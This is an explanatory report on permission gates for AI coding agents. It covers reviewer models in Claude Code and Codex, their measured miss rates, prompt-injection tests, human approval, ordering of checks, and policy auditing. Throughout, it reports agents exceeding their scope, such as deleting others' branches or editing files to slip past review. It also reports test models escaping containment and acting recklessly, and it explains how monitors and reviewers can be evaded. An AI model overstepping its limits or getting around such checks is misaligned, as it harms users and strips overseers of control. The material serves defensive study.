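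| After repeated blocks | The user decides after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The turn stops after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

Unlike the other company's reviewer, Codex's reviewer reads tool results. This lets it check which branch a command refers to, but the results may contain text that an attacker planted. Neither reviewer reads the acting model's private reasoning.

A block in Codex binds the acting model more firmly than the user, who can approve one retry of exactly the same call. The retry goes back to the reviewer along with the user's approval, but the reviewer may still refuse it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of block.

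Trębacz and colleagues argue for using a separate model call because training and instructions push the acting model to complete the task, so it tends to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. A reviewer with only one question to answer is under less of that pressure, and developers can test and improve it separately.

### What the companies measured

Both companies tested their reviewers before release. OpenAI reports recall, so its 90.3% for overreach corresponds to a miss rate of 9.7%.

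| Reviewer | Test set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 0.4% false blocks |
| Auto mode | 52 real actions that went beyond the request | 17% misses |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% misses |
| Auto-review | Real requests to leave the sandbox, which users had approved | 0.9% blocked |
| Auto-review | Synthetic cases of overreach | 90.3% recall |
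| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections of three kinds | 99.3% recall |

The 17% figure is the most informative one for auto mode because it comes from actions Claude actually attempted. It is also the least precise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30% based on 52 cases. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed.

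By Anthropic's figures, the first stage alone would block 8.5% of harmless calls and miss 6.6% of the real overreach. Adding the second stage reduces the share of harmless calls blocked to 0.4%, but it also releases some dangerous calls that the first stage had caught, raising the miss rate to 17%. Anthropic accepted that trade-off because an agent making hundreds of calls could hardly work with 8.5% of its harmless calls blocked.

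In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, one user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. The original branch request could lead to the same mistake. Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

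OpenAI's tests rely mainly on constructed cases because too few dangerous ones arose in its employees' ordinary work. The prompt-injection figure covers remote code execution, stolen secrets and uploads to outside servers. Recall falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and tampering are included, though Trębacz and colleagues found that many of the additional missed actions were too minor to block. The two companies' figures don't show which product is better, because the test cases differ and Codex's reviewer receives only calls that the sandbox has already stopped.

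### AmPermBench

The first independent test gave a much worse result. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests to delete branches, cancel jobs, restart services and remove stored files. The requests varied in how clearly they named the target, how many things they might affect and how sensitive the environment was. Each task included targets that belonged to the user's job and similarly named ones that did not. A typical request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812".

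The researchers ran the requests in April 2026, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the acting model in auto mode. A model labeled each of the 253 actions that changed something, and a person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 44. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions outside the permitted scope, a miss rate of 81.0%. It blocked 22 of the 111 permitted actions, or 19.8%.

Part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% comes from coverage:

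| Actions outside the permitted scope | Number | Let through | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by the reviewing model | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
| File edits that skipped review | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| All | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |

If u is the share of dangerous actions that skip review and m is the reviewer's own miss rate, the user experiences a miss rate of

u + (1 − u) · m

Here u is 51/142, or 36%. Even if the reviewer had missed only 17% of what it saw, the overall miss rate would have been about 47%.

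The unreviewed edits arose because the test environment kept its list of stored files in an ordinary file inside the project. When an agent couldn't find the command for removing a stored file, it often edited the list directly. Auto mode treats such edits as routine programming and exempts them from review. The setup is artificial, but many real projects also contain files that control live systems, and reverting an edit through version control may be too late if a system has already acted on it. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) reports that the exemption was still in Claude Code 2.1.288.

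The reviewer missed 17 of 22 out-of-scope actions in the branch tasks. Incomplete coverage can't explain this, because the agents used only version-control commands, all of which went to the reviewer. Ji and colleagues noticed that it tended to flag commands that deleted several branches but allow those that deleted a single branch belonging to somebody else. It seemed to respond more to the size of an action than to who owned the branches.

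The rest of the difference comes from the workload. Anthropic's test sets contained ordinary work and cases of overreach that somebody had noticed. AmPermBench consists entirely of borderline requests, with permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Ji and colleagues therefore don't think the two miss rates contradict each other, and 81.0% is not an estimate for everyday use.

### What the user left unsaid

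Reviewers may also lack the information they need to match AmPermBench's labels. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. Under the original requests, the three reviewers missed 54%, 93% and 80% of the actions outside the permitted scope, respectively. But 132 of the 143 actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool result. For example, if a user asks an agent to delete old files without saying whose, the reviewer has seen no rule against deleting a colleague's files.

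A reviewer can then be strict or lenient but not accurate. Claude Code's reviewer missed fewer unpermitted actions than the other two products' reviewers, but it also blocked 37% of permitted actions. For all three products, the difference between the rates at which the reviewer blocked permitted and unpermitted actions was not statistically significant.

The researchers then gave the reviewers the same recorded actions again, with the missing rules added to the requests:

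| Reviewer | Misses before | Misses after | False blocks before | False blocks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which rarely happens when developers just make a reviewer stricter. The added rules came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct. A user's own description of the scope would probably help less.

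Stronger reviewing models didn't bring the same gain. Codex's reviewer missed 77 of 84 actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. With Claude Opus 5.5 as reviewer, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the model declined to give any second-stage verdict and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block. In the prompt-injection tasks, the same change raised false blocks from 23 to 134 of 224 permitted actions. Trębacz and colleagues had found that stronger models were better at judging both risk and intent, presumably on cases where the intent was in the text.

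Tool results became valuable once the rules were explicit. A command to cancel a job may contain only a number, with the owner's name appearing only in an earlier listing. In a common test procedure with ten model settings, reviewers given explicit rules missed 60% of the forbidden job cancellations without tool results and 4% with them. Anthropic withholds tool results as a protection, but this can make such violations harder to catch.

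DEPUTYBENCH (2026) pairs two versions of each office task, one in which the action is authorized and one in which it isn't. In 140 of its 142 tasks, both versions start with identical text and differ only in the state of the environment. A deterministic checker that reads only this text must therefore be wrong on one version of each of those 140 tasks.

Codex's remaining misses had a different cause. Its reviewer rates both how well the request authorizes an action and how much damage the action could do. In one run with explicit rules, it rated 30 medium-risk actions as having little authorization but approved 16 of them, mostly because the effect looked small or reversible. A team that wants a firm limit on whose branches an agent may delete would have to state in the policy that low risk can't make up for missing permission.

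### Hardening and prompt injection

Anthropic strengthened auto mode before making it the default. In a two-week pilot, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions and sent Anthropic the ones that worked. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. In a second round, with attacks Anthropic had never seen, the updated reviewer caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Anthropic reports that the miss rate over both sets fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would normally attempt, so 7% isn't the miss rate for ordinary work.

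Anthropic also added hard denials, which are actions the reviewer is supposed never to approve, even if the user asks for them, such as sending secrets outside. A user who insists has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organizations can add their own hard denials, such as deletions on the team's server. For these actions, the reviewer no longer has to judge whether the user consented, which is where most of the earlier misses occurred. A model still decides whether a given command counts as a prohibited deletion, so the reviewer is not a fixed rule.

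In July 2026, Trajectory Labs ran a prompt-injection evaluation that Anthropic commissioned. It tested 72 scenarios ten times each, with and without the reviewing model. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as fraud or stolen data.

| Acting model | Without reviewer | With reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
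| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero is little evidence of how well auto mode's reviewer works. Without the reviewer, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so it had almost nothing left to stop. The Codex result is better evidence that a reviewer helps, since the success rate fell by more than two thirds. But turning on auto-review also puts the agent back in its sandbox, and the evaluation didn't separate the two effects.

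The test had other limits. The attacks had been optimized against an older Claude model, both products used a browser connection without the vendors' own safeguards, and OpenAI released a new version of auto-review soon afterwards. A later demonstration showed that an attack outside the tested scenarios could still succeed.

Anthropic also tested auto mode on the sandbox escapes from Siren. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* that auto mode blocked 96% to 100% of the cases of misaligned use when Anthropic replayed them. O'Rahilly and Kaviani used Siren both to tune and to test auto mode, so new kinds of escape would be a harder test.

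### Judgment without a guarantee

The case for a reviewing model is that the same command can be harmless or harmful depending on who asked for it and where it goes. For example, a routine push to the team's private repository would be a leak if it went to a public one. A rule that matches "git push" can't distinguish the two, but a reviewer given the request and the destination can allow one and block the other. It can also catch dangers that nobody wrote a rule for. In one of Anthropic's internal cases, an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing data chose a role with full control of the cloud account, and the reviewer identified this as far more access than the request called for.

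Trębacz and colleagues describe leaving the decision to a model as giving up determinism for expressivity. A fixed rule returns the same verdict each time, but a model may not. Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code's reviewer the same 24 forbidden actions three times, under the original requests, and it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. An administrator can read a deny rule and know what it will do to a matching command, whereas a block rule in the reviewer's instructions only makes a block more likely.

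A second objection is that the reviewer may share the acting model's weaknesses. In the versions that Yang and colleagues tested, each product used a reviewer from the same company as the acting model, and Qwen Code used the very same model for both jobs. If the acting model reads "old branches" as including those on the server, a closely related model may well read it the same way. Let p be the probability that the agent proposes a dangerous call. The probability that the call runs is

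p · m′

where m′ is the reviewer's miss rate on the dangerous calls that this agent actually proposes. If the two models tend to make the same mistakes, m′ is higher than the miss rate on a general collection of dangerous calls. Anthropic's 17% comes from Claude's own overreach and so includes some of this effect. OpenAI's synthetic cases may not.

Withholding the agent's comments keeps the agent from persuading the reviewer, but it doesn't correct a misunderstanding that both models learned in training. A different kind of reviewer might help. JevAct, the system in *Think Before You Act* (2026), divides the work between ordinary code, which checks facts such as dates and amounts in the tool records, and a model trained to answer fixed questions with probabilities. According to the paper, however, the errors of such decision models overlapped with those of ordinary language models in one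 evaluation.

JevAct was also built to improve an agent's work rather than to contain the agent. It sends a doubtful change back at most twice. After the second time, the agent's next proposal runs unchecked. This limit keeps a mistaken reviewer from blocking a job forever, but it also means that a constraint enforced this way is never binding, because the agent can violate it after two rejections.

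Both vendors acknowledge such limits. Anthropic writes that "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate", and it recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to production systems. It also says auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully. OpenAI calls auto-review an improvement for long-running work but "not a deterministic security guarantee". Its testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues warn against relying on auto-review to catch a model that deliberately hides its aims, since such a model could make its requests look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions.

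## Comparing the checks and putting them in order

People and reviewing models both let some dangerous calls through, so choosing one or both requires knowing how often each fails on the same calls. Anthropic published such a comparison in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

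The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the model alone stopped 800 commands and the testers alone stopped 6, so the remaining cells of the table follow by subtraction:

| | Model blocked | Model allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
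| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A harness that required approval from both the model and the user would have stopped 137 + 800 + 6 = 943 commands, only six more than the model stopped alone, and users would have had to answer every prompt. If the model and the testers had made mistakes independently, the testers would have refused about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the model allowed. They refused 6, so the commands that the model allowed were apparently harder for people to recognize too.

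If a harness instead lets the user overrule the model's blocks, it stops only the commands that both the user and the model refuse, 137 here. The real number would probably be higher, because a user who is rarely asked and sees the reviewer's objection should pay more attention than one answering a long series of routine prompts. The result is still a reason for caution about designs like Claude Code's, which return the decision to the user after repeated blocks.

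The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed flat. Part of the decline may be a selection effect, since people who click quickly see more prompts in the same time.

The experiment has several limits. Anthropic was testing its own product, which it wanted to make the default. The testers weren't working on their own code, so a wrong answer had no consequences for them, and a developer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully. Every test command was dangerous, so the experiment couldn't measure the false-block rate, and a model that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the results are weak evidence about requests with unclear limits, on which AmPermBench found that auto mode missed most violations.

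Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Willison wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results and would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

### Flagged sessions from ordinary use

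Anthropic also compared the two arrangements in real work, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It included only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm, and again from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 corresponds to damage such as deleting rows from a production database.

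Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode involved harm at level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

Nobody assigned these sessions to a mode at random. Developers who work on live systems may prefer to approve calls themselves, and their sessions would contain more serious harm in either mode. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones (6.3 divided by 2.4), the rate of serious harm across all sessions would be the same in both modes. A manual session can also contain calls that ran under a standing approval, so the 6.3% doesn't measure only people's judgment.

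The experiment isn't subject to self-selection, and the sessions involve real work. Together they make it likely that a reviewing model catches more than a typical user who faces many prompts. They don't show how the model compares with a careful person who reviews a few important calls.

### The usual order

A harness doesn't have to choose a single check. Products with several usually apply them in roughly this order:

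| Check | Effect on the old branches |
|---|---|
| Fixed deny rules | The harness refuses any command it recognizes as a deletion on the shared server |
| Sandbox | Commands that need only the project folder can run, but they can't connect to the server |
| Narrow allow rules | Fetching a colleague's work runs without review |
| Reviewing model | It decides whether a push to the server fits the user's request |
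| Person | The user decides after repeated blocks, or when a rule requires a question |

This order varies by product. In Codex, the sandbox comes before the reviewing model. In Claude Code, the two work independently, so even if the reviewing model approves a command, the sandbox can still confine it when the command runs.

The order matters because some checks can approve a call for good. If every check could only veto, a call would run when all of them passed it, and rearranging them would change the time and cost but never the result. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) writes this kind of permission as a conjunction. In simplified form:

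permit = g₁ ∧ g₂ ∧ … ∧ gₙ

Each g is a mandatory check, and the call runs only if every applicable check returns 1. A check that fails or returns no answer blocks the call.

Suppose one check is an allow rule for all Git commands. If the harness consults it before the rule against server deletions, the deletion runs. If the deny rule comes first, the harness refuses the call. If there is no deny rule, the allow rule still lets the deletion run without review by the model or the person.

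Developers can put a safety check too late in the order without noticing. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a library for building agents on Claude Code, lets a developer supply a function that decides on calls no earlier step has settled. Anthropic warns that a call approved at an earlier step skips this function, so any safety check inside it silently doesn't run. The library warns about two such configurations. Putting the check in a hook avoids the problem, because hooks run first and their refusals hold even in bypass mode.

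*Metis* (2026), which describes a harness for software agents, gives another reason for a fixed order. The harness checks for plan mode, in which the agent may not change anything, before it applies the ordinary rules. An allow rule left over from earlier work therefore can't authorize a change during planning.

A harness could also combine risk signals into a score and block a call when the score reaches a threshold. *Trust Is Not a Score* argues against using such a score for mandatory conditions. Suppose the signals for a server deletion are 1.0 for missing permission, 0.1 for size and 0.2 for difficulty of repair. Their average is 0.43, so a threshold of 0.5 lets the call through even though nobody permitted it. Codex's reviewer similarly approved poorly authorized actions because their effects looked small. A score is still useful for deciding which calls to examine more closely.

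Speed is another reason to put fixed checks first. Matching a rule takes almost no time, while a reviewing model may need several seconds and a person may take hours to answer. Each check should therefore handle the cases it can decide reliably, so that fewer reach the slower checks after it.

### What reaches each check

Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and the other three led to a question for the user.

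These numbers measure interruptions, not how much harm the checks prevented. In a separate test, the reviewer blocked 0.9% of requests that users had approved. At that rate, it would refuse six or seven of 720 harmless requests, so the seven refusals may have stopped few real dangers or none. Some of the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox may also have done damage that the reviewer had no chance to stop, such as overwriting unsaved work in the project. Trębacz and colleagues note that the proportions depend on the task and the sandbox settings.

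If too many harmless requests reach the reviewer, OpenAI advises fixing the boundary before loosening the reviewer's policy. An administrator can add a writable folder or allow a precise command, such as the project's test runner. Allowing every command that starts with "python" would also reduce reviews, but it would remove much of the boundary the reviewer guards.

### Running a command before judging it

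A reviewer that sees only the command for running a script like tidy.sh has to guess at its effects. *Shall We Approve?* tests a different order with a system called Caper:

1. Caper saves a snapshot of the container in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off and withholds the output from the agent.
3. It gives a reviewing model a short report of changed files, reads of protected files and attempted connections.
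4. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

The researchers built 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command starts a project tool that also deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Without the report, Caper's reviewer blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. With the report, the figures fell to 1.0% and 7.8%.

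The same change helped in Claude Code, with GLM-5.3-Flash as the acting model and GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer. Harm fell from 62.7% of the dangerous tasks under auto mode to 6.9% under Caper. On SABER, a benchmark with a wider range of harms, it fell less, from 14.8% to 10.0%. The researchers designed the 102 tasks around effects that don't show in the command text, so the tasks favor their method.

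Somebody other than the acting model has to make the judgment before the changes become final. YoloFS, an earlier system, shows the agent what its command changed and lets it undo them. In the same tasks, 35.3% of runs with YoloFS ended in harm.

Caper switches the network off because it can restore files but can't recall a message that has left the container. In a trial run, it could report an attempted connection to the team's server, but not which branches the server would delete. A script could also behave differently if it detects the sandbox, and the researchers didn't test such scripts.

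### The expected cost of a check

A simple formula combines the two kinds of error with the price of checking. Let q be the share of calls that are dangerous, m the miss rate, f the false-block rate, H the average harm from a dangerous call that runs, B the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless call, and R the cost of reviewing one call. The expected cost per call is then

C = q·m·H + (1 − q)·f·B + R

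Suppose one call in 1,000 is dangerous and causes $5,000 of harm if it runs. A wrong block costs $1, since the agent can usually find another way, and each review costs one cent. These four values are invented, but the miss rates in the table come from Anthropic and from Ji and colleagues, and the false-block rate in both reviewed columns comes from Anthropic.

| Per 1,000 calls | No check | Anthropic's rates | AmPermBench's miss rate |
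|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 100% | 17% | 81.0% |
| False-block rate | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Expected harm | $5,000 | $850 | $4,050 |
| Wrong blocks | $0 | $4 | $4 |
| Reviews | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| Total | $5,000 | $864 | $4,064 |

The rates come from different tests, so the totals illustrate the formula and don't predict actual losses. The last column combines a miss rate from a stress test with a false-block rate from everyday work. With AmPermBench's own false-block rate of 19.8%, wrong blocks would cost $198 and the total would rise to $4,258.

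With these values, the reviewing model is worth its price even in the last column. At Anthropic's miss rate, it saves more than it costs if more than about one call in 300,000 is dangerous. At AmPermBench's higher miss rate, the threshold is about one in 68,000, and about four fifths of the expected harm remains, so a team that expects ambiguous requests needs another safeguard as well.

In Anthropic's experiment, human testers and the model checked the same commands. The model's misses would leave $551 of expected harm and the testers' misses would leave $4,321, before counting the cost of the testers' time.

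An average also hides how the losses are distributed. One loss of $5 million and 1,000 losses of $5,000 count the same in the formula, but the single large loss might bankrupt a small company. For harm on that scale, it makes sense to accept a higher average cost in return for a firm limit.

### Which constraints to bind early

The formula also helps decide whether to forbid a kind of call in advance or leave each case to a reviewer. Take all attempts to delete a branch on the server, and let p be the share of them that would be harmful. A complete ban prevents the harm but also blocks every legitimate deletion, at an average cost of (1 − p)·B. A reviewer lets some harmful deletions through, at an average cost of about p·m·H if the small terms for wrong blocks and reviews are left out. The ban is cheaper when

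p / (1 − p) > B / (m·H)

Suppose a blocked deletion costs $5, because somebody has to do it by hand, and a harmful deletion still costs $5,000. With a miss rate of 17%, the ban is cheaper if more than about one in 170 attempted deletions would be harmful. With a miss rate of 81.0%, that threshold drops to about one in 810.

Irreversible harm favors early binding because it makes H large. Rare legitimate use also favors it, because a ban then blocks few useful calls. A ban on server deletions might inconvenience somebody once a month, while a ban on all pushes would interrupt work every day. Leaving rare dangers to a person is also risky, since Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

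The calculation assumes that the ban covers every harmful deletion and nothing else, so the constraint also has to be easy to state and enforce, as "This login can't delete branches" is. A fixed rule against publishing anything confidential would block too much or too little, because whether a document is confidential may depend on its contents, its recipient and what the company has already announced.

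Some limits that users leave unsaid are easy to state. Yang and colleagues covered all 128 AmPermBench tasks with eight short scope statements. When they added these to the requests, the share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. Clear limits helped the agents finish the work as well as stay within scope. The statements alone don't enforce the limits, but a team can turn many of them into rules or login permissions.

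Decisions about frequent, reversible actions are better made late. An edit to a source file is easy to undo, and a developer can't list every useful edit beforehand. Boundary-Bench's losses of 7 to 18 percentage points give a rough idea of how much harm a poorly fitted early limit can do. Late binding also suits questions whose answers don't exist when the task starts, such as whether fix-login still contains work that somebody needs.

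Many constraints can be divided between a rule fixed in advance and a decision made at run time. For example, an administrator can fix which servers an agent may push code to, and a reviewing model can decide whether a particular push to one of them fits the request. If the reviewer makes a mistake, the code still can't go to a server outside that list.

### Safeguards that relied on one another

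Multiple checks protect a system only if they don't all depend on the same assumption. The checks in Anthropic's 2026 cybersecurity tests shared one. Claude models were supposed to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target, but a network left open by mistake let them into outside organizations' systems.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the open connection resulted from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environment. Neither company knew the connection was open. Anthropic had left out the safeguards used in its released models so that it could measure what the models could do, and it acknowledges that this is safe only if the environment keeps the models contained.

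The instructions relied on the same containment. They said there was no internet access but didn't forbid using it or limit where the model could search. The models' caution in turn depended partly on the instructions. One model recognized that its target was a real company but treated it as part of the exercise because the company was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target.

Everyone involved had treated the network limit as a constraint bound at deployment, but nothing enforced it. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. After a longer investigation, it concluded in September that the models had also acted recklessly and interpreted the evidence in ways that favored continuing.

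Anthropic tested other checks on the recorded runs and found that some depended on the same false description. Auto mode would have blocked 66% of one model's actions and 55% of another's, but only 7% of a third's. Anthropic suspects that the third run looked like an ordinary exercise, which the reviewer had been instructed not to block. A separate monitor flagged only about 1% of the first model's actions when it read the model's reasoning, because the reasoning described everything as simulated. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

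Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer, the environment's configuration. Its new rules require evaluators to verify the network isolation before every evaluation and to watch runs as they happen, using a monitor that knows the permitted scope. Evaluators must also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". Unlike a statement that there is no access, this instruction still applies if somebody leaves the connection open.

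## What an auditor can establish

Suppose a branch disappears from the team's server overnight, and a month later an auditor has to find out how. The auditor wants to know what the rules forbade at that moment, who could have changed them, whether the harness checked every call, and why it allowed the one that deleted the branch. An auditor can prove some of these answers before an agent runs, but depends on what the harness saved for the rest.

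### What was forbidden at that moment

If a team keeps its settings in version control, an auditor can look up the text of every rule on any date and see who changed it, but the rules in force on a particular machine may have been different. Claude Code merges rules from five places and applies most edits while it runs, and a developer's personal settings are usually not in the team's repository. The harness therefore has to save the merged rules with each session and after every change. It should also record its version number, since two versions can enforce the same settings differently.

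A flag service can keep a history of each flag's values, with the time and author of every change. That history doesn't record which value a harness used, and a harness with a cached copy may have used the old value for another 40 seconds after a change, or for hours during an outage. The same value can also start different code on different servers, as it did on the eighth server at Knight Capital. The harness should log the value it used for each call, along with the user and the version of the targeting rule.

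Generated rules exist for only one task. If the harness deletes them when the task ends, the auditor can't recover them by repeating the request, because the model may write different rules the second time. If the harness saves the first rule set and every later addition, anyone can recompute the verdict on any call.

When a human or a model reviews an agent's calls, the auditor can establish which calls needed a decision and what instructions the reviewer had. The auditor cannot establish a complete list of forbidden calls, because none existed.

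Even with the full text of the rules, it can be hard to tell what they forbid together. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that lets a program answer this question. Each Cedar policy permits or forbids some requests. A request succeeds only if at least one permit policy matches it and no forbid policy does, regardless of the policies' order. Cedar has no general loops or side effects, so a compiler can translate policies into formulas for an SMT solver, which can then compare an old and a new policy set, as in Progent. If the new set allows a request that the old one didn't, the solver produces an example. In the paper's tests, an analysis took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

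Suppose a team's policy permits deleting any branch unless it is on the server, and someone adds an age condition to the exception:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"DeleteBranch", resource)
unless { context.location == "server" && context.ageInDays < 30 };
```

The extra condition shrinks the exception, so the agent may now delete every server branch that is at least 30 days old, even though the condition looks like a restriction. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives a similar example with bulk discounts, where the analysis labels the change "more permissive". The AWS service for agents also detects policies with contradictory conditions and permit policies that a forbid policy cancels out. If it finds such an error while an administrator is attaching policies to the gateway that relays tool calls, the operation fails with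 a description of the problem. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) dates the service's general release to March 3, 2026.

An auditor can also write a requirement as a policy. *AutoCedar* (2026) uses this approach to guide a model that drafts policies. Suppose a policy Q permits everything except deletions on the server. If the solver finds that the team's policies allow nothing that Q doesn't permit, they never allow such a deletion, whatever the agent proposes.

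Errors during evaluation need separate attention because Cedar ignores a policy that causes an error, according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024). If a request lacks the location, Cedar ignores any permit policy that reads it, and the request may fail. Cedar also ignores any forbid policy that reads the location, so another policy may allow the deletion. Cedar's validator catches most of these mistakes in advance if the developer supplies a description of the possible requests.

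### Who could change it

A permission table can be correct today and still allow the agent to obtain a dangerous right tomorrow. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, stated this problem exactly. Their access matrix is the usual table of permissions, with subjects such as programs as rows and objects as columns, and only a fixed set of commands can change it. Each command checks that certain rights are present and then adds or removes rights, rows or columns. For example, an owner could pass on the right to delete a branch:

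```
command confer_delete(owner, friend, branch)
  if own in (owner, branch)
  then enter delete into (friend, branch)
end
```

The safety question is whether any sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that doesn't already contain it. An owner can always grant a right to others, so the auditor first removes the subjects trusted not to do so, then asks the question about the remaining subjects.

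Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide the safety question for every system. Their proof uses an access matrix to imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject that owns the next one, rights stand for the symbols and the machine's current state, and commands carry out its steps. A particular right then appears in the matrix exactly when the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that decided the safety question for every matrix could therefore predict whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

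An auditor can still prove that a particular system is safe, or choose a kind of system whose safety is easier to decide. An algorithm can decide safety if every command performs only one operation, though Harrison and colleagues considered such systems too limited to be realistic. Forbidding the creation of new subjects and objects also makes safety decidable, but the time needed probably grows exponentially.

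The take-grant model represents rights as arrows in a graph and limits the commands to four rules. A subject with a "take" right over something may copy any right that thing holds. A subject with a "grant" right over something may give it any of the subject's own rights. A subject may also create new subjects and objects, and give up rights it holds. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* gives exact conditions under which a subject can obtain a right, and a test whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph.

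Suppose an agent can use whatever a build machine has access to, and the build machine can use whatever is in a password store. The store contains a login that can delete branches:

```
agent --take--> build machine --take--> password store --delete--> server branches
```

1. The agent takes the build machine's "take" right over the password store.
2. The agent takes the "delete" right over the server branches from the store.

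At the start, the agent's row in the matrix gives it no right to delete anything on the server, so an auditor who reads only that row would miss that the agent can acquire one. Removing either "take" arrow prevents this, provided there is no other route. Analysis is fast partly because the model is crude. For example, it can't represent an agent that may pass on its right to read a branch but not its right to delete it. An auditor can reason in much the same way about a capability graph, where a group with no references in or out stays isolated.

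In an agent toolchain, the subjects include everyone who can alter a decision. These are the people who can edit the settings files, those with write access to the flag service and, for generated rules, those who may approve an expansion. A person who answers approval questions can often create standing approvals too. Administrators can change a reviewing model's instructions, and the vendor can replace the model.

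The list has to be specific to a machine. For Codex, OpenAI distributes its own mandatory settings through a cloud service, macOS device management and local files, partly so that it can try different configurations on different teams. The auditor therefore has to find out which set a user's machine received.

### Whether the check ran on every call

A log of permission decisions contains only the calls that reached the permission check. To find calls that bypassed it, the auditor needs a separate record, such as the deletion log on the team's server. Each deletion by the agent's login should match an allowed call in the harness log. If one doesn't, either somebody used the login by another route or the harness failed to log the call.

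A missing verdict can also be normal. Claude Code's auto mode doesn't review most file edits in the project, and a standing approval lets later calls run without a new approval. The harness should log these calls with the exemption that applied, so the auditor can distinguish them from a bypass. Similarly, the AWS service's policies cover only tool traffic that goes through the gateway. If the agent also has a shell with its own server login, a proof about the Cedar policies doesn't cover what the agent does through that shell.

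Some constraints can't be enforced by any monitor, even one that sees every call. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers mechanisms that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. These mechanisms can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. A violation of a safety property is certain after finitely many steps, and nothing the program does later can repair it. Monitors are limited to these rules because they see only the steps taken so far and can't examine what the program might do next.

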